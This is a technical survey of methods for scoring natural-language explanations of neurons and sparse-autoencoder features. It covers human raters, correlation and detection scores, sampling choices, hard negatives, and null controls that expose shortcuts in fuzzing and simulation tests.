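The trial in *Beyond Top Activations* makes it hard to accept hurried crowd workers' ratings as a gold standard, which is what the paper calls human evaluation. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 unaided human ratings per neuron. The main study collected 540 per explanation. Unaided human ratings were more accurate than SigLIP only when there were more than about 1,000 of them. However, the trial used ordinary image categories, which probably suited SigLIP.

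The workers spent about a second on each image. In the trial, their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the same neurons. In the main study, the workers' kappa was only 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. Some explanations there, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", were nearly impossible to apply. The first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), had estimated the workers' error rate at 13%, using five neurons with clear-cut concepts such as lizards. So human error seems to depend a good deal on what people have to recognize.

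None of this involved text. The formulas would carry over, because they need only activations, labels and a rough guess at the labels. Rating text would probably cost more, because passages take longer to read than images do to view, and for many units a rater would have to judge single tokens in context. A text study would also need a substitute for SigLIP, and for concepts that SigLIP recognized badly, importance sampling was barely better than uniform sampling. The ranking of methods is the result least likely to transfer. The researchers suspect that language-model explanations would do better on SAE features, which are easier to describe from top examples.

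### Plausible or faithful

Raters who judge whether an explanation seems right are measuring its plausibility, which is whether it makes sense to a person given the evidence they see. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on what the neuron or feature actually does.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* warns against adopting explanations that are intuitive and appealing but incorrect. In one example, GPT-4 had explained a GPT-2 XL neuron as "days of the week". The neuron activated for "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. People expect neurons to respond to things like days of the week, so a rater who saw only the Wednesday sentence would probably accept the explanation.

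Human raters can also underrate an accurate explanation. A rater who expects one theme might mark down "trains and invertebrates" because it sounds strange, even though it is closer to the truth than "trains". Raters who judge plausibility favor explanations with a single theme, but many units respond to several unrelated things.

### What the words cover

Even a careful rater has to decide what an explanation means. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* notes that explanations "often need their own explanations". It uses the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", which could include or exclude 2000 and 2003 because English speakers use "between" both ways, depending on the context. The researchers chose to include both years.

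Two readers can score the same explanation differently, without misunderstanding the English or the neuron, because one includes the end years of a range and the other doesn't. Suppose a neuron activates only on the four years from 2000 to 2003. The explanation has perfect precision and recall for a reader who includes the end years, but a reader who excludes them takes it to cover only 2001 and 2002, so its recall falls to 0.5. If the neuron instead activates only on 2001 and 2002, the second reader finds the explanation perfect and the first gives it a precision of 0.5.

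An explanation can also be unclear about whether it refers to words or to things. "The year before 2002" refers to 2001, so on a literal reading the neuron should respond to that phrase too. The researchers approximated each explanation with a short list of words or phrases and left ambiguous sentences out of their tests. This tests the neuron more fairly, but it removes the cases where someone using the explanation would hesitate. A scorer that always reads "between" the same way would also hide the ambiguity, because its predictions would be consistent even if people using the explanation disagreed.

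### People as the intended users

A good reply to all these complaints about human raters is that explanations are for people. An explanation that a person can't apply has failed, even if a language model can use it to predict activations almost perfectly. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this when they ask for a readable approximation. *automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists correctness and human interpretability as separate aims and limits explanations to one or two brief sentences.

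Accuracy and ease of understanding can conflict. In the study of image models, the correlation for Linear Explanations in an automated test rose from 0.24 to 0.38 when the method used an average of 4.7 concepts per ResNet-50 neuron instead of one. The longer explanations were more accurate but are harder to understand. An automated score can measure the gain in accuracy, but researchers need to test the explanations with people to find out whether people can still use them.

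The reply supports using human raters to judge whether an explanation is usable, but not whether it is true, which depends on the unit's activations. To test both, researchers can ask people to apply an explanation and then check their answers against those activations, as Bouchacourt and Brison did with medical experts.

The choice of raters also matters. *Beyond Top Activations* acknowledges that crowd workers may favor simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. A Mechanical Turk worker might well fail to apply an explanation about bone regeneration that a doctor would find clear, so a study of explanations meant for doctors should recruit doctors as raters.

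## Can a description of only the strongest activations score well?

An explanation that fits only a unit's strongest activations can earn a simulation score close to 1, even if the unit is also active on many other tokens. This happens partly because the correlation formula gives large activations far more weight than small ones. Top-and-random sampling also leaves out most weak activations and most near misses, which are passages that fit the explanation but don't activate the unit. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the other.

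### How a few peaks dominate the correlation

Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on ten of 1,000 tokens, 1 on another 100, and 0 on the remaining 890. The mean activation is 0.2. The average squared activation is 1.1, so the standard deviation is √(1.1 − 0.2²) = 1.03.

If the explanation covers only the ten peaks, the scorer might predict 1 for those tokens and 0 for all the others. These predictions have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0995. Activation times prediction averages 0.1 over the 1,000 tokens. The correlation is this average minus the product of the two means, divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

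$$r=\frac{0.1-0.2\times 0.01}{1.03\times 0.0995}\approx 0.96$$

That is nearly a perfect score for an explanation that misses 100 of the 110 active tokens, or 91%.

Now suppose that the explanation covers all 110 active tokens and the scorer predicts the same strength for each. The predictions have a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.313, and the average product is 0.2:

$$r=\frac{0.2-0.2\times 0.11}{1.03\times 0.313}\approx 0.55$$

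The complete explanation scores far lower because the formula squares the differences. The ten peaks account for half of the unit's total activation but 91% of its total squared activation.

The complete explanation scores lower because the scorer predicted the wrong strengths. If it had predicted 10 for the peaks and 1 for the weak tokens, the correlation would be 1. If it had predicted 3 for the weak tokens, the correlation would be 0.90, still lower than the 0.96 for the explanation that omits them. A short phrase rarely indicates how strongly a unit responds to each thing it covers, so a researcher who picks the higher-scoring of two explanations will sometimes pick the less complete one.

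How much this matters depends on how uneven the activations are. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no prediction could capture most of the variation in SAE features' activations because the features are so rarely active. That holds if a feature's nonzero activations are all fairly similar. In the example above they are not, so the yes-or-no prediction that finds every active token captures only 31% of the variation (0.55 squared).

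### When weak activations can be ignored

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), Anthropic's study of SAE features in a one-layer language model, argues that getting strong activations right matters most because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. The argument is strong for a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is close to linear. For larger models, by the paper's own account, it rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments. The number of tokens also matters. In the example, each weak token has a tenth of a peak's activation, but there are ten times as many weak tokens as peaks, so the two groups would have the same total effect even if the effect were perfectly linear.

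Whether a description of only the strongest activations is enough also depends on its use. An engineer who flags text only when a unit's activation exceeds 5 doesn't need to know what an activation of 1 means. Someone who treats any activation as a sign of the concept does, and so does someone who plans to remove the feature from the model's computation altogether.

In 2023, OpenAI claimed only that, according to GPT-4, an explanation scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior" (quoted in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*). The peaks-only explanation's score of 0.96 is consistent with that claim, but it doesn't show that the explanation covers the unit's whole behavior.

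### Why OpenAI mixed top and random passages

Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons why OpenAI reported scores on a mix of top and random passages as well as on random passages alone. One was that neurons activate rarely, which makes it hard to get a representative sample. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, five random passages have a 99.5% chance of containing no activation, and the correlation is then undefined.

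*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the mix for the same reason. Its test had ten fragments of 64 tokens, and a random sample of only 640 tokens will probably contain no strong activation unless the feature is very common. The paper says that random fragments alone would be better if the sample were large enough.

OpenAI's other reason was that many neurons have several meanings, so a simple explanation of the whole neuron may not exist. The team wanted to know whether its method would work if researchers solved that problem. A neuron's strongest activations often share one theme, so they approximate that case. Scores on the mix were higher than scores on random passages, which were generally low.

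Looking only at the strongest activations was a sensible way to test a new method, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether a unit has one meaning, because it partly assumes the answer. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one when researchers look just at the top examples. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which writes several descriptions for each unit, reports that unit 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL responds to several distinct concepts, although it had earlier been labelled as having a single meaning.

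### The blind spot for explanations that are too broad

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score under this sampling. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If half the text that fits the explanation contains "2001" instead of "2000", the explanation's precision is 0.5.

OpenAI's test used five top passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so the explanation gets them right. The error can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages do, then the probability that at least one of the five does is:

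$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", this probability is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, an explanation that is wrong half the time can score 1.

Even when such a passage turns up, it has little effect on the score. If each top passage contains "2000" once, the scorer correctly marks five tokens out of 640 and wrongly marks one, and the correlation is still 0.91. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* argues that this is why explanations scoring at least 0.8 had an average precision of only 0.64 in its audit.

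Adding more random passages helps only slowly. A test needs 693 of them for an even chance of including at least one with "2001", and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. EleutherAI's detection test had 20 random passages, which gives a 2% chance. Paulo and colleagues used 100 non-activating passages, which gives about a 10% chance, but a single mistake would lower the accuracy on their 200-passage test by only half a percentage point.

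This error matters even though it is rare. "2000" may be just as rare, and someone who uses the explanation will apply it to text about those years, where it is wrong half the time.

The version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* has an additional problem because it uses only random fragments in which the feature's activation varies. The feature's activation is zero throughout a fragment that contains "2001" but not "2000", so drawing more fragments would never bring such a fragment into the test.

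The contributions list in OpenAI's 2023 paper credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations could be too broad, and with finding a "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI points out that a scorer could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation for such a neuron.

Top-and-random sampling can also hide the fact that an explanation is too narrow. Few random passages weakly activate a sparse feature, so Bricken and colleagues observe that the test mostly measures whether the scorer can tell the feature's large activations from zero.

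### What weak activations contain

A feature's weak activations can occur on different kinds of text from its strong ones, so a description of only the strong ones can be wrong about the weak ones. Bricken and colleagues checked this for a few features whose meaning simple rules could detect. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share is 98% for activations above 5, but only 25% when the feature is barely active. "Arabic script" therefore describes the strong activations very well but is wrong for three quarters of the weakest. Most of the feature's total activation still comes from Arabic text.

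A feature for DNA sequences gave a different result. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA. At lower levels, the feature's activations often didn't match a rule that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. But in all but two of the mismatches that the researchers inspected, the feature had activated on DNA that the rule missed, for instance because the sequence contained a space. So weak activations are off-topic for only some features, and researchers have to check each one. Both features come from a very small model, and the team chose them because they were easy to check.

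For a broader sample, one of the researchers scored 412 slices of the activation range from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The slices with stronger activations fitted his overall interpretation better. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some learned features may be slightly misaligned with the ideal ones, which would make the learned features behave inconsistently at low activations.

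Such checks are slow. According to *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Anthropic introduced a specificity analysis in 2024 that rates explanations by having another language model predict activations from them.

EleutherAI also found that scores were lower for weaker activations in SAEs trained on GPT-2, especially in smaller SAEs. This could be because the weak activations are noise, because they have a second meaning, or because the explainer never saw them.

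### Explanations written from the whole range

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples shown to the explainer affects scores. They had Llama 3.1 70B explain features from only the strongest activating examples, from random activating examples, or from examples spread across the activation range. They scored the explanations of more than 500 features on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 non-activating ones. The table gives median scores. The embedding score measures how well the explanation works as a search query for activating passages.

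| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread across the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations based on only the strongest examples scored slightly worse on fuzzing and detection, and slightly better on the embedding score. They were better at ruling out non-activating passages but missed more of the weakly activating ones. The typical differences are small, though, and EleutherAI notes that scores should rise when the explainer's examples match the distribution used in the test, so some of the advantage of whole-range examples comes from how the comparison was set up.

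Individual features can differ much more. The explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when it was given only the strongest examples. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95. The feature probably responds partly to the spelling, which someone who saw only the top examples would not guess.

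Another feature shows the opposite problem. Given the feature's strongest examples, the explainer wrote about food, leftovers and eating, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. Most of the feature's weak activations must also have involved food, because the food explanation did well on a test that drew equally from every activation level. The explainer missed the pattern when the examples were less clear.

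It's probably a mistake to insist on one way of choosing examples for the explainer. A researcher could generate explanations both ways and compare them on a test that covers the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test restricted to the strongest activations would not have revealed the difference in coverage.

### Sampling by activation level

Tests commonly cover the range in one of two ways. Bricken and colleagues divided it into eleven intervals of equal width, from zero to the maximum. Paulo and colleagues sorted the activating passages by strength and divided them into ten groups of equal size. In the example with ten peaks and 100 weak tokens, sampling by equal-width intervals would draw peaks and weak tokens equally often, while sampling by equal-size groups would draw about one peak for every ten weak tokens. Equal-size groups therefore better reflect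 how often each level occurs, but equal-width intervals give a clearer view of the strong activations.

The peaks-only explanation in the example would score poorly under detection with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. If each token were a separate passage, it would correctly classify 9% of the active passages and all of the inactive ones, for an average accuracy of about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

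Covering the full range of activations takes more passages, which is expensive with simulation. Providers of the best closed models don't return probabilities for the tokens in a prompt, so the scorer has to generate its predictions one token at a time. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulation done this way would cost $219,100 for 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 passages per feature, compared with $5,500 for detection.

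Fuzzing and detection seem to agree with people at least about as well as simulation does, while using less compute. Human raters judged on a four-point scale how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The correlation was only 0.32 with the embedding score, which uses even less compute.

Rare features are harder to test, whatever the budget. About 30% of the features in Paulo and colleagues' largest Gemma SAE activated no more than 200 times in ten million tokens, which leaves few examples for each part of the activation range.

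### Hard negatives

Sampling by activation level adds weakly activating passages, but it doesn't help detect explanations that are too broad. Detecting them requires hard negatives, passages that resemble activating ones but don't activate the unit. Paulo and colleagues explain that random passages are too varied to show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, because the word probably won't appear in them.

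Hard negatives can come from passages that activate a similar feature in the same SAE. Each feature has a direction, the list of numbers it adds to the reconstruction when active, and features with similar directions often respond to related text. For the "2000" neuron, passages that activate a unit for "2001" would expose the error.

In 2024, EleutherAI tried using passages that activate a neighboring feature as negatives, but put the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that are active together. Such a passage may also activate the feature under test, so researchers have to check the recorded activations before counting it as a negative. At Paulo and colleagues' rate for detection with Llama 70B, finding the same error reliably with 3,000 random passages would cost about $17,600 for 100,000 features, instead of $588 with 100 passages.

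Hard negatives also make scores harder to interpret. A test full of near misses doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary text, so its results aren't comparable with those of an easier test. *Beyond Top Activations* avoids this by using importance sampling, which corrects for how often it draws each image. A scorer may also fail a hard test even when the explanation is good. In EleutherAI's fuzzing tests, the scorer did very badly on passages with wrongly marked tokens, even though the researchers had chosen those tokens at random.

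### Rank correlation

Another remedy is to change the scoring formula to Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation and each prediction with its rank, so a peak of 10 counts as only slightly higher than an activation of 1. In the worked example, the score of the peaks-only explanation drops from 0.96 to 0.32, and the score of the explanation that covers all 110 active tokens rises from 0.55 to 0.999.

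Bricken and colleagues used this measure in 2023. For each feature, Claude predicted activations on 60 examples of nine tokens each. Half the examples came from across the activation range, and the team used weights to correct for including so many active tokens. When Claude gave every token the same prediction, which leaves the correlation undefined, they recorded a score of zero.

Rank correlation is a good choice if weak activations are meaningful, but it can be too harsh if they are noise. Three quarters of the tokens that barely activate the Arabic feature are not Arabic, and a good description would get a lower rank-based score for failing to predict them. Rank correlation also requires a predicted strength for every token, so it saves no computation over ordinary simulation, and it can't reveal errors on passages outside the test. Reporting Pearson and Spearman correlations together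 would at least show when a high score depends on a few strong activations.

### What recent pipelines use

Later papers have adopted these remedies unevenly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still scored features on five top fragments and five random ones, used GPT-3.5 to predict the activations, and kept the rule excluding random fragments without any variation. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's behavior into several components and uses the neuron's activations to revise its explanations, which should help when a neuron has multiple meanings, but it still presents higher activation correlation as its main evidence of success.

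SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, has moved from correlation to yes-or-no predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025) describes the SAEBench score as the share of unfamiliar sequences for which the scorer correctly predicts whether the feature is active. Strong activations no longer dominate the score, because a weak activation in the test counts as much as a strong one. However, the choice of sequences still determines how many weak activations and near misses the test includes.

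At least one recent study uses hard negatives. For its human test, *SAEExplainer* (2026) paired each activating text with a non-activating text of similar meaning.

The change of formula also makes old and new scores hard to compare. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports "AutoInterp" scores of about 0.8 for its SAEs. If these follow SAEBench's formula, the scorer was right about roughly four in five sequences. In OpenAI's 2023 study, a score of 0.8 was a correlation, and fewer than 1% of neurons reached it.

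## Can the test be passed without reading the explanation?

A scorer can be right about many passages without using the explanation. To find out how many, researchers run null controls, in which they replace the explanation with an uninformative one, or the scorer with a simple rule, and recompute the score on the same passages. If the score barely changes, the original score was weak evidence about the explanation.

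### Constant answers

The simplest control gives the same answer every time. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility*, SAEBench tests a feature on 14 passages of 21 tokens. Two contain some of the feature's strongest activations, two come from the rest of its activation range, and ten are random. The scorer lists the passages in which it expects the feature to be active, or answers "None". A rare feature is usually inactive in all ten random passages. When it is, "None" is correct for 10 of the 14 passages and scores 0.71, because SAEBench reports plain accuracy.

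A scorer that marks every passage inactive gets 10 of 14 right and scores 0.71, so only scores above 0.71 improve on ignoring the explanation. A scorer that finds only one of the four active passages and raises no false alarms gets 11 right and scores 0.79. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores of about 0.8, which, if calculated the same way, are less than a third of the way from 0.71 to 1.

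Answering "None" scores worse for common features, because some of the random passages will be active. SAEBench counts a passage as active if the feature's activation on any token exceeds 1% of its maximum.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem. It averages the share of active passages that get a "yes" and the share of inactive passages that get a "no". Giving every passage the same answer scores 0.5, and the scorer that finds one active passage in four scores 0.63. EleutherAI used balanced accuracy in 2024 because its detection test had 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones, so answering "yes" to everything would have given a plain accuracy of 0.71. Giving every passage the same answer also scores 0.5 on the ranking version of the detection score, which van der Ben and colleagues use.

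### Shuffled, empty and generic explanations

One control replaces the scorer with a constant answer, while the other common controls keep the scorer and change what it reads. One of these gives the scorer a shuffled explanation, meaning one taken from another unit. EleutherAI plotted a scorer's results with random explanations next to its results with real ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran the shuffled control on Jev, a commercial model that chooses among a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For 50 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, Jev's balanced accuracy on detection was 0.803 with the real explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones. Two small open models of the same type failed the control, with simulation scores of 0.012 and 0.000 for real explanations, no better than for shuffled ones.

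A shuffled explanation can make a scorer look more dependent on explanations than it is. Such an explanation usually describes something specific that none of the passages contain, so a scorer that follows it will answer "no" to every passage. The same scorer might use other clues if the explanation were vague or missing.

Testing a scorer with blank explanations can make the explanation seem more necessary than it is. Chen trained a small scorer on explanations and passages from 360 features, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on 100 other features. The scorer kept only 12% of its score when Chen left the explanation blank, but it had not been trained on blank explanations. With shuffled explanations, it kept 31%. A second copy, trained without any explanations, reached 0.438, or 83% of the full score, so the text and layout of the passages were enough for most of the score.

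Scoring a generic explanation, such as "nouns", shows how much of a score comes from broad facts about language. Suppose that a unit activates equally strongly on 20 of 1,000 tokens, all of them nouns, and that the text contains 200 nouns. A scorer that marks every noun gets a correlation of 0.29, although it is wrong about 180 tokens. An explanation written for that particular unit should score higher than 0.29.

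Beating all three controls is still a weak test of an explanation. "Animal" would pass for the imaginary pets neuron, because it is far more informative than an unrelated explanation. A different kind of control applies the same scoring procedure to a network with random weights.

### Token lookup tables

In 2023, OpenAI used a more demanding baseline, a token lookup table. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the table stores a neuron's average activation on each token and predicts that average wherever the token appears. OpenAI also had GPT-4 explain the table's top entries.

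The table contains data about the neuron but no explanation, so it isn't strictly a null control. It tests whether an explanation adds anything to a list of words. Take the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and suppose a quarter of the word's occurrences follow one of these. The table predicts the same value for every "stop", which gives a correlation of about 0.5 if the word is rare. The explanation "the word stop" also gets about 0.5, and only an explanation that mentions the context can do better.

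Neurons on which the table does badly are therefore good places to look for sensitivity to context. According to the contributions list in OpenAI's paper, Dan Mossing found many nontrivial neurons this way, including some that respond to similes.

Other units may be fully explained by a lookup table of tokens. EleutherAI looked for features whose activations came mostly from 20 or fewer distinct tokens, placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones, and checked whether the feature still activated. A substantial share of features in the early layers of GPT-2 did. A high score on such a feature shows that the scorer can do the easy task of matching words to a description.

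### One fuzzing item from Neuronpedia

All these baselines use the text or the proportion of active passages. Chen studied rules that use neither the text nor the explanation. These rules rely only on how the researchers built the test, for example where they cut a passage, which tokens they marked, or the order in which they listed the passages.

The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of SAE features and the results of scoring runs. A stored fuzzing run has about 25 passages for one feature, 20 active and 5 inactive, with tokens marked in each.

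Suppose the explanation is "words for round or circular shapes". Neuronpedia's software creates an active passage by extracting 17 tokens from a longer text, centered on the strongest activation. If that activation is on "circular", "circular" becomes the ninth token. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the strongest one in the passage, so it marks "circular" and perhaps a neighbor such as "disc".

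An inactive passage, such as one from an article about taxes, has no activations to mark, so the software marks a set number of tokens at randomly generated positions, for instance the second, sixth, thirteenth and sixteenth. Because the software restarts the random number generator from the same value for every passage, all the inactive passages in a run have marks at the same positions, which hardly ever include the ninth.

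A scorer is supposed to decide whether "circular" and the marked words in the tax article are words for a round shape, but it can do well by checking only whether the ninth token is marked. Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored runs covering 500 randomly chosen features from one layer of GPT-2 small, and its balanced accuracy averaged 0.979. The language models that had scored those runs averaged 0.838. All but one of the runs were scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 0.864, or Llama 3.1 70B, which averaged 0.812.

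The strongest activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of the active passages. The rule can accept more than that share, because the middle token also gets a mark whenever its activation is at least 30% of the strongest. If the rule rejected every inactive passage, it must have accepted about 96% of the active ones.

One weakness in this result is that Neuronpedia stores the text, the activations and the scorer's answers, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the current code and inferred which version had produced the runs. The marks on active passages are fairly reliable because they follow from the stored activations, but their positions on inactive passages depend on the inferred starting value. When Chen assumed random positions instead, the rule's balanced accuracy fell to 0.880. That is still above the stored scorers' average of 0.838, but the rule then beat them on only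 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

### What cropping does to simulation scores

Cutting passages around the peak also gives away answers in simulation. A rule can predict 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others. If the unit is active only on middle tokens, Chen shows that the correlation is:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of tokens in the middle, 1/17 for these passages, and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' activations divided by their mean. The formula does not depend on the explanation. With 20 active passages of equal strength and five inactive ones, the middle activations have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 (in units of the peak), so $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.89.

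Real features also activate on neighboring tokens and have peaks of different heights. On the 500 features, the rule's average correlation was 0.73. On a set of 50 features, Jev and Llama 3.1 8B both scored well below the rule when they used the real explanations.

### The number of marks

Inactive passages in the fuzzing runs also tend to have more marks than active ones, a second clue that doesn't depend on the guesswork about positions. The software marks only tokens above the 30% threshold in active passages, but it gives each inactive passage as many marks as the average number of tokens with any activation in the active passages, rounded up. In the GPT-2 runs, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

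All the inactive passages in a run have the same number of marks. A rule that answers "no" to passages with that number and "yes" to the rest had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. Its only errors were on the roughly 6% of active passages that had the same number of marks as the inactive ones. This is stronger evidence than the result for the middle token, because both counts follow from the stored activations.

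The clues vary between data sets. Chen also examined 27 newer runs for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B. The passages in these runs are 127 tokens long, and the peak can be anywhere in them. Checking the middle token is nearly useless there, but counting the marks works even better than on GPT-2. Delphi, the successor to the scoring library that EleutherAI released in 2024, no longer centers passages by default, but it always marks the token at position 24 of 32 (counting from zero) in an inactive passage and rarely marks it in an active one.

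| Fuzzing items | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule's balanced accuracy | Stored scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | number of marks differs from the inactive passages' | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | middle token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | number of marks differs from the inactive passages' | 0.981 | 0.794 |
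| Delphi, default settings | position 24 has no mark | 0.978 | none |
| Delphi, default settings | number of marks differs from the inactive passages' | 0.944 | none |

Chen built the delphi items locally, so there are no stored scorers to compare with. Another flaw in the same code was that it used the same random seed to choose the explainer's examples and the test examples, so the explainer had already seen 10 of every 50 active test passages.

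SAEBench also centers its passages, but it shows them without marks, and the task is only to judge whether the feature is active. A rule based on marks can't be applied there, so the control that matters is giving the same answer for every passage.

### A bound on rules that use only the marks

How well any rule of this kind can do depends on how differently the test marks active and inactive passages. Suppose that a rule answers "yes" to a share $q_+$ of active passages and $q_-$ of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}(1+q_+-q_-)$. If the rule looks only at the marks, $q_+-q_-$ can't exceed the total variation distance between the two sets of marks, written TV. This is the largest difference between the probability that an active passage's marks fall in some group of patterns and the probability that an inactive passage's do. So:

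$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\text{TV})$$

If active and inactive passages never have the same pattern of marks, TV is 1 and some rule based on the marks gets every answer right. If the patterns follow the same distribution in both kinds of passage, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat 0.5. The inequality is a standard result in statistics. It implies that test designers can prevent this shortcut by equalizing the distribution of mark patterns across active and inactive passages.

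### Passage order in OpenAI's data

Simulation tests with top and random passages also reveal which passages are active. Chen sampled 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's public release, where the files list each neuron's five top passages first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the others had an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4, which had the explanations, averaged 0.160, and the rule scored higher on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data.

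This shows that a predictor can score 0.227 without any information about individual tokens. It doesn't show that GPT-4 cheated, because GPT-4 never saw the order. Suppose a neuron activates equally on 10 of the 64 tokens in each top passage and on nothing else. The rule is then wrong about the other 54 tokens in each of those passages, but its correlation is still 0.29.

Chen separates this effect from skill at picking out tokens by splitting the correlation in two:

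$$r=\eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b+\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w$$

The within-passage correlation $r_w$ compares activations and predictions after subtracting each passage's average, so it measures whether the scorer picks the right tokens inside a passage. The between-passage correlation $r_b$ compares the passage averages. The weight $\eta$ is the square root of the fraction of activation variance that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta$ is the same quantity for the predictions.

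If a prediction is constant within each passage, then $\hat\eta=1$, the within-passage term vanishes, and the score is $r_b\,\eta$, which can't exceed $\eta$. Predicting each passage's true average throughout that passage would score exactly $\eta$, which averaged 0.288 across the 400 neurons.

The split matters when researchers compare scorers. Given the same explanations and passages, Jev averaged 0.197, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from differences within them. Jev's advantage was mostly in identifying which passages were active, and it had no detectable lead on rank correlation.

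GPT-4 still showed some skill within passages, where its correlation averaged 0.143. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that most of its total of 0.160 came from this skill. The rule based on order has no such skill but gets a higher total than GPT-4.

### Do scorers use the clues?

Although a rule can pass a test, a language model may pass it another way. The best evidence comes from the few items where the position of the marks points to the wrong answer. In the runs for the first 50 features, three language models each judged 11 active passages with no mark in the middle and 5 inactive passages with one. They accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the active passages and rejected all the inactive ones, so they followed the misleading clue in 5 of 48 cases.

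The sample is small and depends on rebuilt marks, but it suggests that the models were judging the words. If they had relied on the middle token, they would presumably also have scored higher than 0.838.

The number of marks is harder to rule out. The models tended to do better on features where counting the marks worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. Chen points out that the correlation could also arise because some features activate more sharply than others, which would make both tasks easier.

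A model can pick up regularities in its training data, such as the centering of Neuronpedia's passages. The small scorer that did nearly as well without explanations was trained on those passages. On passages without the centering, the version trained with explanations fell from 0.526 to 0.193.

### Do the clues change which features look best?

Many researchers use scores only to rank features or compare SAEs. A clue that raised every score equally would not harm these uses. Chen tested for harm by having Jev score 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's centered passages and once on natural passages, where the peak is at a random position. Before the analysis, Chen decided to count the clue as harmful if scores on centered passages followed the middle-token rule's scores more closely than they followed the scores on natural passages.

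The results did not meet the criterion. Jev's scores on the centered passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with Jev's scores on the natural passages, and 0.512 with the middle-token rule's scores. Features that looked well explained on the centered passages mostly looked well explained on the natural ones too.

The order probably did change somewhat, though. Chen estimated that random variation alone would have allowed correlations of about 0.9, higher than those observed. The centered passages were also shorter (17 tokens against 64), and only 5 of every 25 were inactive, while 5 of every 10 natural passages were random. Either difference could have changed the order. The criterion could also have missed a milder distortion, because in simulated data it usually detected harm only when the middle-token rule had a weight of at least 0.6 in the scores.

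Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on centered passages to 0.331 on natural ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The two sets of passages also differed in length and composition, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop was due to centering. Anyone comparing an SAE scored on centered passages with one scored on natural passages should still expect a gap unrelated to the explanations.

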